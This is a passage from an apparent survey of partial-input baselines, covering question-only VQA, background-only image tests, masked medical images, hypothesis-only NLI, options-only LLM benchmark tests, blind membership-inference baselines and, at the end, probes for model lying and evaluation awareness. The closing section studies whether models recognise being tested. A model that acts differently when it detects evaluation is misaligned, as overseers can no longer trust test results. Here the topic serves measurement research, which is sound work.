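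Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, broke the link more thoroughly. They grouped the questions by their opening words and their answer, so that all the "What color is the…?" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. Then they put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In the resulting dataset, VQA-CP, the usual answer to these colour questions might be "white" in training and "black" at test, while the kinds of photograph stay the same.

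There is no fixed chance level when thousands of answers are possible, but always giving the commonest training answer for each question type provides a baseline:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Basic model with image and question | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% |
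| Neural Module Networks | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) | 59.7% | 36.3% |

Access to the image raised the basic model's accuracy by nearly 9 points on VQA v2 and by less than 4 on VQA-CP. Of the two middle-ranked models, Stacked Attention Networks led Neural Module Networks by 0.4 points on VQA v2 but trailed by 2.5 on VQA-CP, so held-out accuracy ranked them in the wrong order for the shifted test.

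The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. On counting questions, MCB scored 37.5% on VQA v2, against 31.0% for the question-only model. On VQA-CP the two scored 12.0% and 11.6%, so the image barely helped. On yes/no questions, MCB fell from 77.9% on VQA v2 to 41.0% on VQA-CP, which is worse than random guessing. On the remaining questions, which ask for things like colours and objects, MCB fell only from 51.8% to 40.6%, while the question-only model fell from 27.2% to 7.1%, so MCB was clearly using the images for those questions.

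VQA-CP is a harsher test than the reversals described earlier. No pairing of question type and answer should occur in both the training and test sets, so a model that learned the training distribution perfectly would give the correct test answers zero probability. The nuisance-varying family excludes such cases. Agrawal and colleagues also retrained every model on the new training set, so the two columns show results from separately trained models.

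Some of the loss was avoidable, though. Agrawal and colleagues modified Stacked Attention Networks so that one part of the model identifies what is in the image without receiving the opening words of the question, while another part predicts the kind of answer required. The model can then answer "black" to a colour question because it detected black in the image and classifies black as a colour. It did significantly better than the original on VQA-CP.

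More recent models also miss some changes in the image. Elazar and colleagues tested BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, on VQA v2. BLIP changed its answer in 65% of cases when they kept the question and swapped in a different, randomly chosen image, and in 90% when they kept the image and replaced the question. They checked by hand and found that only about 8% of such swaps leave the correct answer unchanged.

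### Backgrounds without the object

Xiao and colleagues removed the object from ImageNet-9 photographs in three ways, then trained and tested models on each version. The models scored 54.3% when a black rectangle covered the object, 50.3% when strips of the background filled the rectangle, and 70.9% when the object was blacked out along its outline. Chance is 11.1%, and a model trained and tested on whole images scored 86.0%. Models probably scored much higher on the outline version because the silhouette reveals what the object is, although this version also leaves more of the background visible than a rectangle does.

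The same researchers trained models on several kinds of image and tested each model on all the others. In the "next-class" images, every object appears on a background from the next class in a fixed list, so the background is consistently wrong. "Background only" in this table means the version with background strips:

| Training images | Original images | Own-class background | Random-class background | Next-class background | Background only |
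|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| Original, four times as many | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Random-class background | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |
| Next-class background | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% |

The model trained on original images loses 25 points of accuracy when objects are moved from a background of their own class to one of the next class. Most of that loss already appears with random backgrounds. With nine classes, a random background matches the object only one time in nine, compared with half the time in Waterbirds, so most random backgrounds are misleading.

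As with the pre-trained models described earlier, accuracy on backgrounds alone is a poor measure of how much a model depends on them. Quadrupling the training data made the model slightly better at classifying backgrounds alone, with accuracy rising from 40.5% to 43.6%, but also less easily misled by them, as the drop in accuracy from own-class to next-class backgrounds shrank from 25 points to 19. The model trained on next-class backgrounds scored below chance on backgrounds alone because it had learned to associate them with the wrong classes.

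Training on random backgrounds almost eliminates the dependence on backgrounds, since accuracy then varies by only about 2 points across the four kinds of image that contain the object. Accuracy on original images falls from 86.0% to 73.2%. A model trained on objects pasted onto their *own* class's backgrounds scored 75.0% on the originals, so nearly all of the drop comes from training on pasted images, and losing the background signal accounts for about 2 points.

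These figures also show a limit of the bound from the theory section. With 86.0% accuracy on whole images and 50.3% on backgrounds, the full model can be wrong on at most 28% of the images that the background-only model gets wrong. The full model's error on next-class backgrounds was 51%. Pasting explains about 12 points of this. Much of the rest is probably because the photographs that a background-only model gets wrong tend to have uninformative backgrounds, such as a plain wall. Photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a fish in a typical bird setting, are rarer and harder, and the held-out data contain too few of them to measure how well the model classifies them.

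Xiao and colleagues estimate that the model trained on original images needs the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. They count an image if the model classifies the original correctly but fails when the object is pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself causes some of those failures, so the true share is probably lower. They also found that 87.5% of objects have at least one background that makes a model predict the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for the worst background for each object, so this figure doesn't measure how often such images would occur.

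Testing a model on the object alone doesn't cleanly measure object recognition either. The model trained on original images scored 63.2% on objects against plain black, while one trained on these object-only images scored 84.2%, so the images contained much evidence that the first model failed to use. In recent experiments, Bersch and colleagues use black, white and random-noise backgrounds for their object-only controls, which makes the result less dependent on one unfamiliar background.

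### Medical images without the lesion or organ

Medical images are a useful case because doctors can say which part of the picture should matter. The studies here mostly report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 at chance.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks to classify skin lesions after hiding progressively more of each image. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to about 70% of the image so that it no longer revealed the size of most lesions. The AUC was highest on whole images and fell as they hid more, but even at the last stage it was above 0.67, the AUC for a group of 157 dermatologists in an earlier study. Training and testing on entirely black images gave 0.50, so the score didn't come from an error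 in the procedure.

The comparison with dermatologists is loose, because they judged a different set of images and could see the lesions. The masks may also have leaked a little information, since each rectangle was centred on its lesion and the largest lesions still needed larger rectangles. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole score, and photographs of skin lesions often contain rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles that could correlate with the diagnosis.

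When Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on one collection and tested them on another, accuracy was lower overall, but networks that were never shown a lesion still did much better than chance. A shortcut that both datasets share still works on outside data. In a separate experiment, networks did worse when given expert maps of the features doctors look for than when given healthy skin alone.

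In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each chest X-ray, removing most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what remained. They got results similar to those from whole images and concluded that several ways of testing COVID-19 classifiers were unfair, because the networks were learning patterns unrelated to the disease.

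Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, repeated this kind of test with about 93,000 X-rays and five conditions from PadChest, a less studied collection. They trained separate models on whole images, on the lungs alone, and on images without the lungs, removing either the exact lung shape or a box around the lungs. On pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), every model scored between 0.85 and 0.93 when tested on the kind of image it was trained on. With the box removed, the lowest score for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia.

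Some conditions leave signs outside the lungs, so a classifier can score well with the lungs hidden without using a shortcut. Effusion may be visible just beyond a tight mask, and an enlarged heart is visible unless the mask covers the heart. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so its score is harder to explain this way. A classifier given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray's angle scored lower on pneumonia, at 0.60, so the region outside the box contained more information about the diagnosis than those three facts.

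Sourget and colleagues also tested the models trained on whole X-rays on the masked images. For every condition, these models did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, and for some conditions their lung-only scores were close to chance or below it. Both kinds of image are unfamiliar to the model, so comparing them is more informative than either score alone. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the tight mask around the lungs also removes nearby tissue and may disturb what the network detects at the edges.

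The other task, diagnosing glaucoma, gave a more reassuring result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, a small region at the back of the eye. On a dataset of 1,345 eye photographs, the AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.68 with the whole image. It was 0.58 with the disc masked, and 0.44 when a box hid the disc's outline as well. The surroundings seem to have hurt performance more than they helped. However, the dataset is small, and the score of 0.58, slightly above chance, may be another case of a mask revealing the shape of what it covers.

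### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

After the first hypothesis-only results, researchers began to use partial-input tests as a quality check on new datasets. Feng and colleagues object that a dataset can pass the check and still be trivially easy. In their simplest example, they copy each SNLI hypothesis three times, give each copy a different one of the three labels, and replace the premise with the name of that label. A model given only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because identical inputs have conflicting labels, while a model given both parts can read the label from the premise. Testing the premise alone would expose this trick, but not the code words described earlier.

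Nobody would build such a dataset by accident, so Feng and colleagues tested whether real data contain cues that need both parts. They gave their hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its earlier errors. With the full premise, BERT scored 88.3%. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added word is "camera". The model changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, apparently because many training premises describe children smiling at cameras.

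A person would not call that a valid inference, but it's arguably weak evidence about the world, since children in photographs tend to smile. The experiment shows that the hypothesis-only test misses something in SNLI, but the amount it identifies is modest.

SICK is more worrying. Its hypothesis-only score in the table above exactly equals the share of the most common label, so it would pass the test. But Gururangan and colleagues note that earlier research had found that simple features, including the number of words the two sentences share, were highly predictive of SICK's labels. As in the HANS experiments, a hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap. Feng and colleagues give another example, SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected the wrong answers to fool partial-input models. BERT soon solved it easily when given the full input. That alone doesn't prove that BERT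 used a shortcut, but it shows that defeating weak classifiers didn't make the dataset hard.

As Feng and colleagues point out, a low score rules out only cues that are in the chosen part of the input and that the chosen model could learn from the available data.

### What a high score says about full-input models

Many researchers inferred from the high scores that models learn to exploit the cues. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in inference datasets, takes above-chance accuracy on partial inputs as a sign of this. Gururangan and colleagues had more direct evidence. They split each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Their best full-input model scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part, and 87.6% and 64.1% on the same parts of MultiNLI. They concluded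 that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

The same results can be read more favourably. The hard examples are by definition the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that copied that classifier would score 0% on them. The full model scored 72.7%, which means it usually overrode the cue. Hard examples may also be difficult for unrelated reasons, such as an ambiguous caption, in which case even a model that ignored every cue would show some of the gap.

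*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge why an AI agent failed, recommends counting losses as well as gains in this kind of analysis. The difference between the two accuracies is

$$\text{full-input accuracy} - \text{partial-input accuracy} = \text{gains} - \text{losses}.$$

On SNLI, the full model gains 24.0 points by getting hard examples right and loses 4.4 by getting easy ones wrong. The net gain of 19.6 points matches the difference between 86.5% and 67.0% up to rounding. Accuracy on the hard examples alone would not show the losses.

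A model that ignores the premise can't do better than the best possible hypothesis-only model, so modern full-input models must be using the premise. In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, DeBERTa-large scored 91.3% on MultiNLI, while their best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%. By the bound from the theory section, DeBERTa must be right on at least 77% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong. It is still unclear how often a model relies on the hypothesis alone when the premise points to a different label.

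Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by hand in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. One SNLI hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. They moved her to the Sahara, which makes the label entailment, and left the hypothesis unchanged. They edited 300 SNLI examples in this way, 50 for each possible change of label, and ran a RoBERTa model that scores 91% on the ordinary test set. It had never trained on edited examples. Its accuracy was:

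| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and score close to zero. A simple word-counting model that saw both sentences scored 16%, so the edits didn't introduce an obvious new cue. On 300 further examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa also scored about 75%.

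The experiment shows that the model can use the premise when the hypothesis suggests another answer, but not that the hypothesis has no influence. Accuracy is 18 points lower than on the ordinary test set, and when a neutral example became an entailment, the model was wrong more often than right. With 50 such examples, the standard error is about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details and reasons, and the model may have treated these as signs of neutrality even after the edited premise confirmed them. But these edits could also be the hardest to write convincingly.

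Elazar and colleagues tested more models with the premise swap described earlier and counted how often an answer other than "neutral" changed. Models changed their answer in at least 97% of cases on RTE, a small inference dataset, but in only 47% to 82% on MultiNLI, depending on the model. DeBERTa-large, despite its 91.3% accuracy, kept its original answer in almost a third of cases.

Across their datasets, a low partial-input score usually went with high attentiveness. Where the partial-input model beat always guessing the most common label by less than 10 points, full-input models nearly always changed their answers after the swap. High scores were much less predictive of attentiveness. In reading comprehension, partial-input models beat that baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet full-input models changed their answers in more than 95% of cases. This supports Srikanth and Rudinger's view that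 a high score is a warning to investigate further and doesn't establish how the full model works.

The two studies used different datasets and different edits, which may explain why they seem to disagree about natural language inference. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because random pairs of its captions often mention the same kind of person, so the right answer after a swap was "neutral" only 70% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises are still about the hypothesis, whereas a random premise is usually unrelated to it. Crowd workers wrote each of MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses for a particular premise, so its training data probably contain few unrelated pairs. A model could therefore use relevant premises well but still rely on the hypothesis when the premise is irrelevant.

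Consistent with that explanation, Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences, labelled neutral, to the MultiNLI training data of a T5 model, and the share of swaps that changed its answer rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary held-out data stayed at 89.3%. However, the model may have learned only to recognize unrelated sentences, and could still rely on the hypothesis when the sentences share a topic. The swap test also can't detect reliance on word overlap, because two random sentences rarely share many words.

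## Nuisance-only tests of benchmarks for large language and vision-language models

The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 learned their cues from each dataset's training split. Large language models usually answer a benchmark without training on it, and many benchmarks have no training split at all. Researchers have adapted the test in two ways. Some hide part of each item and prompt an existing model with the rest, which measures what the model can already answer without the hidden part. Others use cross-validation on the test set, training a small model on some of the partial items and scoring it on the others. This measures how much a model could learn from patterns in the test set.

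In tests of a prompted model, memorization can be mistaken for a shortcut. If the model's training data included a benchmark question and its answer, the model can give that answer without the image, just as it could if the question's wording gave the answer away. But a cue in the wording would also help other models, and would help on new questions from the same source, while a memorized answer helps only a model that has memorized it, and only on that question. Memorization also raises the model's score on the full item, so its accuracy on the benchmark is no longer a held-out accuracy.

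### Answer options without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on multiple-choice questions with only the answer options shown. The questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (commonsense). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was higher than it would be from always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%, 33 percentage points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the correct answer.

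To test for memorization, the same researchers kept the question but made the options useless, for example by leaving them blank or repeating the right answer four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy on these prompts exceeded the baseline only once, and only slightly. That makes exact memorization of items unlikely, although a model could still have recognized the wording of an answer it had seen.

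Some models seem to infer the missing question from the answer options. On ARC, LLaMA-2 guessed the question and then answered its own guess. In 43 cases, it chose the right option and one of the options answered the question it had guessed. In 42% of those cases, the guess had the same meaning as the original question.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. They also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. When a model tried to guess the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the reasoning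 in this study passed three checks for that problem.

Answer options are not strictly nuisance-only samples, because someone who knows science can often reject a false statement whatever the question is, and that knowledge is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. But some of the signal in the options is simpler than that. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even DeBERTa, an older classifier with about 500 million parameters, scored well above what one would expect from the options alone on some benchmarks after fine-tuning on them.

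### Why 50% without the question does not mean half were shortcuts

Suppose a model answers 90% of 120 four-option questions correctly, and 50% when it sees only the options. Dividing 50 by 90 seems to show that more than half of its correct answers came from shortcuts. But guessing alone gives 25%. If the options reveal the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and the model guesses on the rest, then

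$$k + \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - k) = 0.5,$$

so $k$ is one third, or 40 questions.

Even on those 40, the model may use the question when it can see it. These two models have identical scores on both tests:

| | Model A: always uses the question | Model B: uses the options when they reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 40 revealing questions | 36 | 40 |
| Correct on the other 80 | 72 | 68 |
| Accuracy with the question | 90% | 90% |
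| Accuracy without the question | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after deleting the 40 | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy if the 40 are rewritten to point to a wrong option | 90% | 57% |

None of model A's correct answers came from a shortcut, compared with 37% of model B's.

Deleting the revealing questions lowers model B's accuracy by only 5 points, because it can answer most of the others properly, whereas rewriting the options to mislead the model lowers it by 33 points. Filtering a benchmark is therefore a much weaker test than reversing a cue, and a small drop after filtering doesn't show that a model will stay accurate when the cue is reversed. A large drop is also ambiguous, because the deleted questions may be easier than the rest, as with SNLI's easy examples.

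### Filtering a bank of exam questions

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times from the options alone, which were in random order. It averaged 38.3% and got 1,419 items right all eight times, whereas guessing would produce fewer than one such item. Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku got right at least five times, along with nine that had too few readable answers, leaving 8,128.

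On the remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question. This is below chance because the filter tends to keep items where Haiku's usual choice is wrong. GPT-5.6, a stronger model that played no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5%, so the filter had left in information that a stronger model could use.

A score above 25% does not always mean that a model read the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the same items because it answered "A" 92% of the time, and A is the right answer to 29% of them. Ovcharov therefore subtracts the score that each model's letter habits would earn by themselves:

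$$\text{habit} = \sum_j q_j\, p_j,$$

where $q_j$ is how often the model picks letter $j$ and $p_j$ is how often $j$ is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves half a point.

As a further check, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the answer in position $j$ is $q_j$, the rate at which it picks that position. These rates add up to 1, so the four accuracies average 25%, however uneven the rates are. GPT-5.6's four accuracies averaged 50%.

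The next table shows six of the models, with the question hidden and with it visible. The figures for full questions and for removed items come from a sample of 400 kept and 200 removed items:

| Model | Options only, kept | Excess over habit, kept | Options only, removed | Full question, kept | Full question, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | +26.5 | 78.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
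| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | +8.1 | 73.0% | 74.0% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | +1.5 | 66.5% | 66.8% | 84.5% |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | −1.4 | 64.5% | 58.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | −0.3 | 61.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.0% | −1.2 | 59.5% | 47.2% | 74.5% |

Weighting the two groups by their size in the whole bank gives each model's loss from the filter. Gemma's accuracy on full questions falls from about 56% to 47%, and Sonnet's from 79% to 74%. GPT-5.6 stays at 96%, although it was the best of these models at answering from the options alone, so accuracy on that test did not predict which model would lose the most. However, GPT-5.6 was so close to 100% that the comparison could hardly have shown a loss, and the other models' losses may mean only that the removed items were easier.

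The bound from the theory section gives firmer evidence about GPT-5.6. On the 400 kept items, the model was wrong on 4.2% with the question and 47.6% without it. With the question, it must therefore have been right on at least 91% of the items it missed without the question, so it was using the question on those.

In a later round, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also still scored 24.0 and 10.5 points higher on the filtered items than expected from their preferences for certain answer letters. To test whether they remembered the published exam, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked them to reproduce it. Nobody can derive an examiner's wrong answer from the law, so reproducing one suggests memory. Gemini reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of suitable cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Without the question, they answered these items no better than the others, though the samples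 were too small to rule out a modest effect.

The format of the options also affects the result. On LEXam, another law benchmark, the same test gave chance accuracy. The tested options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question.

Other filters also remove many items. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous knowledge from training data, tested the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-relevant knowledge. Given only the answer choices, three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. Models given the full questions did substantially better on these 405 than on the other 868.

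*BenchMarker* (2026) shows why such a gap is hard to interpret. Models were much more accurate on full questions that they could also answer from the options alone. But when the toolkit classed items as having shortcuts based on how models had succeeded without the question, models were slightly less accurate on the full versions of those items than on the rest. An item that a model can answer from the options may just be on a subject in which the model is strong.

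*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes changing the options instead of deleting items. It pools the options of several neighbouring questions into one list, and the model must assign one option to each question. The model then cannot identify an answer just by recognising a true statement, because the list also contains true answers to the other questions.

### Questions without the image

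Vision-language models take images as well as text, so the equivalent test is to leave the image out. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) did this on six benchmarks. On MMMU, which has college-level questions in 30 subjects, GPT-4V scored 45.1% without images and 53.6% with them, while chance was 22.1%. On MMBench, it scored 17.6% without images and 69.6% with them. How well a score measures vision therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

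The paper also looks for memorized items by comparing each vision-language model with the text-only model it was built from. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, against 25.7% for Mixtral 8x7B, its text-only base. The paper attributes such gaps to test items leaking into the data used for multimodal training. But Mixtral's score rose to 35.1% when its prompt included two worked examples, which help models answer in the expected format. About half of the 17.9-point gap may therefore not be due to leaked items.

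To build a cleaner benchmark, MMStar, the researchers excluded items that more than two of eight text-only models answered correctly, then selected 1,500 of the rest by hand. A high-resolution version of GPT-4V scored highest of 16 models, at 57.1%, whereas GPT-4V had averaged 66.0% on the six existing benchmarks. The selection also favoured difficult items and changed the mix of topics, so this 9-point difference doesn't measure how much GPT-4V had relied on the text.

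*MMMU-Pro* (2024) is a harder version of MMMU that leaves out questions text-only models could answer. It also increases the number of options from four to ten and includes a setting in which the question appears only inside the image. Every model scored lower after each of these two changes. Adding options lowers the chance score from 25% to 10%, so some of the drop from that change would occur even in a model that used no shortcuts.

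*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. Without images or videos, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, so the models kept much of their accuracy on MMMU-Pro even though it had been filtered against earlier models. The ratio has the problem described above, because it counts correct guesses. On a four-option test, a model that scored 60% with the image and guessed at random without it would keep 42% of its accuracy.

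The models in this test often described images that did not exist. When the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell. A filter that asks models to guess may therefore miss items that models can answer without the image. Ovcharov found a similar but smaller effect with legal questions. When the question was withheld, calling the task a guessing game lowered GPT-5.6's score from 52.4% to 47.9%.

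Asadi and colleagues also ran the older form of the test. They fine-tuned a text-only Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions it beat every multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who had no chance to learn the question writers' habits, but it shows that a model can get the top score on this benchmark without seeing the X-rays.

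*MMGist* (2026) pooled items from 18 multimodal benchmarks and averaged five models' text-only accuracy on each item. It then removed yes/no items with an average above 80% and other items with an average above 50%, a total of 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the pool.

### Fitting a model to the test set

Prompting cannot show which patterns a model might learn later from similar data. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore fitted Qwen2-7B to the text of several benchmarks by five-fold cross-validation. In this table, the Qwen scores are the average probability given to the right option, and the GPT-4o scores are accuracies:

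| Benchmark (multiple-choice items) | Qwen2-7B, prompted | Qwen2-7B, fitted | GPT-4o without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 44.8% |
| VSI-Bench | 25.5% | 39.1% | 34.0% |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | 52.3% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | not reported |

Fitting Qwen raises its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, and by 5.4 on MMStar, although the two benchmarks look equally safe when Qwen is only prompted. CV-Bench and VSI-Bench use questions generated from templates, and the answers follow patterns. For example, more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, fitting doesn't help, yet GPT-4o gets more than half of the questions right without the image. This suggests that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge, although a stronger fitted model might find patterns that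 Qwen missed.

Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, aiming at questions whose answers were easy to predict from the text. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 questions from the same templates:

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, without | Filtered, with video | Filtered, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
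| After fine-tuning | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |

Filtering lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 12.7 points without the video and 8.4 with it. The model that had not been fine-tuned also lost 5.4 points with the video, so much of the 8.4-point loss may come from the remaining questions being harder. Here, a text-only score correctly predicted a loss but overestimated its size. On the filtered questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it, so some of what the model learned may have been visual. Before filtering, the gains were 20.4 and 18.8 points, a small difference that might suggest the model had learned almost nothing visual.

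Removing 54% of the questions at random left the gap between the fine-tuned model's two scores at 12.4 points, while the targeted filter widened it to 16.7. On MMMU, where the fitted model had found little, removing 100 questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by random removals.

### Membership inference without the model

Membership inference means deciding whether a text was in a model's training data, for example to detect the use of copyrighted books. A membership inference attack looks for signs in the model's behaviour, such as an unusually high probability for the text. These signs are the semantic feature, and anything in the text itself that separates members from non-members is a nuisance. The nuisance-only test is a "blind" baseline that predicts membership from the text without querying the model.

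Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried such baselines on eight published datasets. They used dates, word counts and rare phrases, and they scored the classifiers on held-out texts. The blind baselines beat the best published attack on all eight, sometimes narrowly. Six of the results are below. Most give the share of members found at a fixed rate of false alarms, which would equal the false-alarm rate for a method that guessed:

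| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers and one later month | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
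| arXiv, two adjacent months | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after 2022. Checking whether a text mentions a date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of members, already more than the best attack found at the same false-alarm rate. The published attacks targeted models such as GPT-3, Pythia and OpenLLaMA, but the baselines would have scored the same for any model.

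These results show that we can't use the datasets to determine whether an attack detected anything in the model. Similarly, we can't use a classifier's held-out accuracy to judge how it performs on the minority group when that accuracy is no higher than nuisance-only accuracy. The results don't prove that the attacks used dates or vocabulary.

In the arXiv rows, the first version compared papers from March 2023 with all earlier ones, while the second tried to balance the data by comparing them only with papers from February 2023. The blind baseline fell from 10.6% to 2.7%, and the best attack fell from 5.9% to 2.5%. The fall in the best attack would be expected if the attacks relied on the papers' age, but the two versions involved different attacks and datasets. Das and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which attacks on Pythia models improved as the time between members and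 non-members grew.

Papers written only a month apart can differ detectably in wording. Papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as papers from the month before to mention "GPT-4" or a label used for one conference's submissions.

Newer benchmarks avoid distribution differences between members and non-members by using models with published training data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) labels texts a model was trained on before a saved checkpoint as members, and texts used later in training as non-members. Because the training order is random, both come from the same distribution. The benchmark also includes blind attacks as a routine check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members across nine kinds of data used to train OLMo 2, and adds a deliberately mismatched version to test how attacks respond to a distribution shift.

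### Probes that detect the format

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Researchers train probes to detect, for example, whether a model is lying or whether it recognizes that someone is testing it. The label can again correlate with a simpler feature of the text.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested a probe for this second property, called evaluation awareness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier studies had trained such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added two mismatched groups: user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation. One probe trained only on the usual two groups, and a second trained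 on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation:

| Prompts | Intended label | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

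The usual probe is about 99% accurate on the matched groups and 3% accurate on the mismatched ones. Devbunova set aside no validation split for this probe, so the 99% may not be a held-out accuracy. By the straight-line formula, the probe would score about 51% if format and purpose were unrelated. Rewriting user requests in a formal style without the benchmark format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

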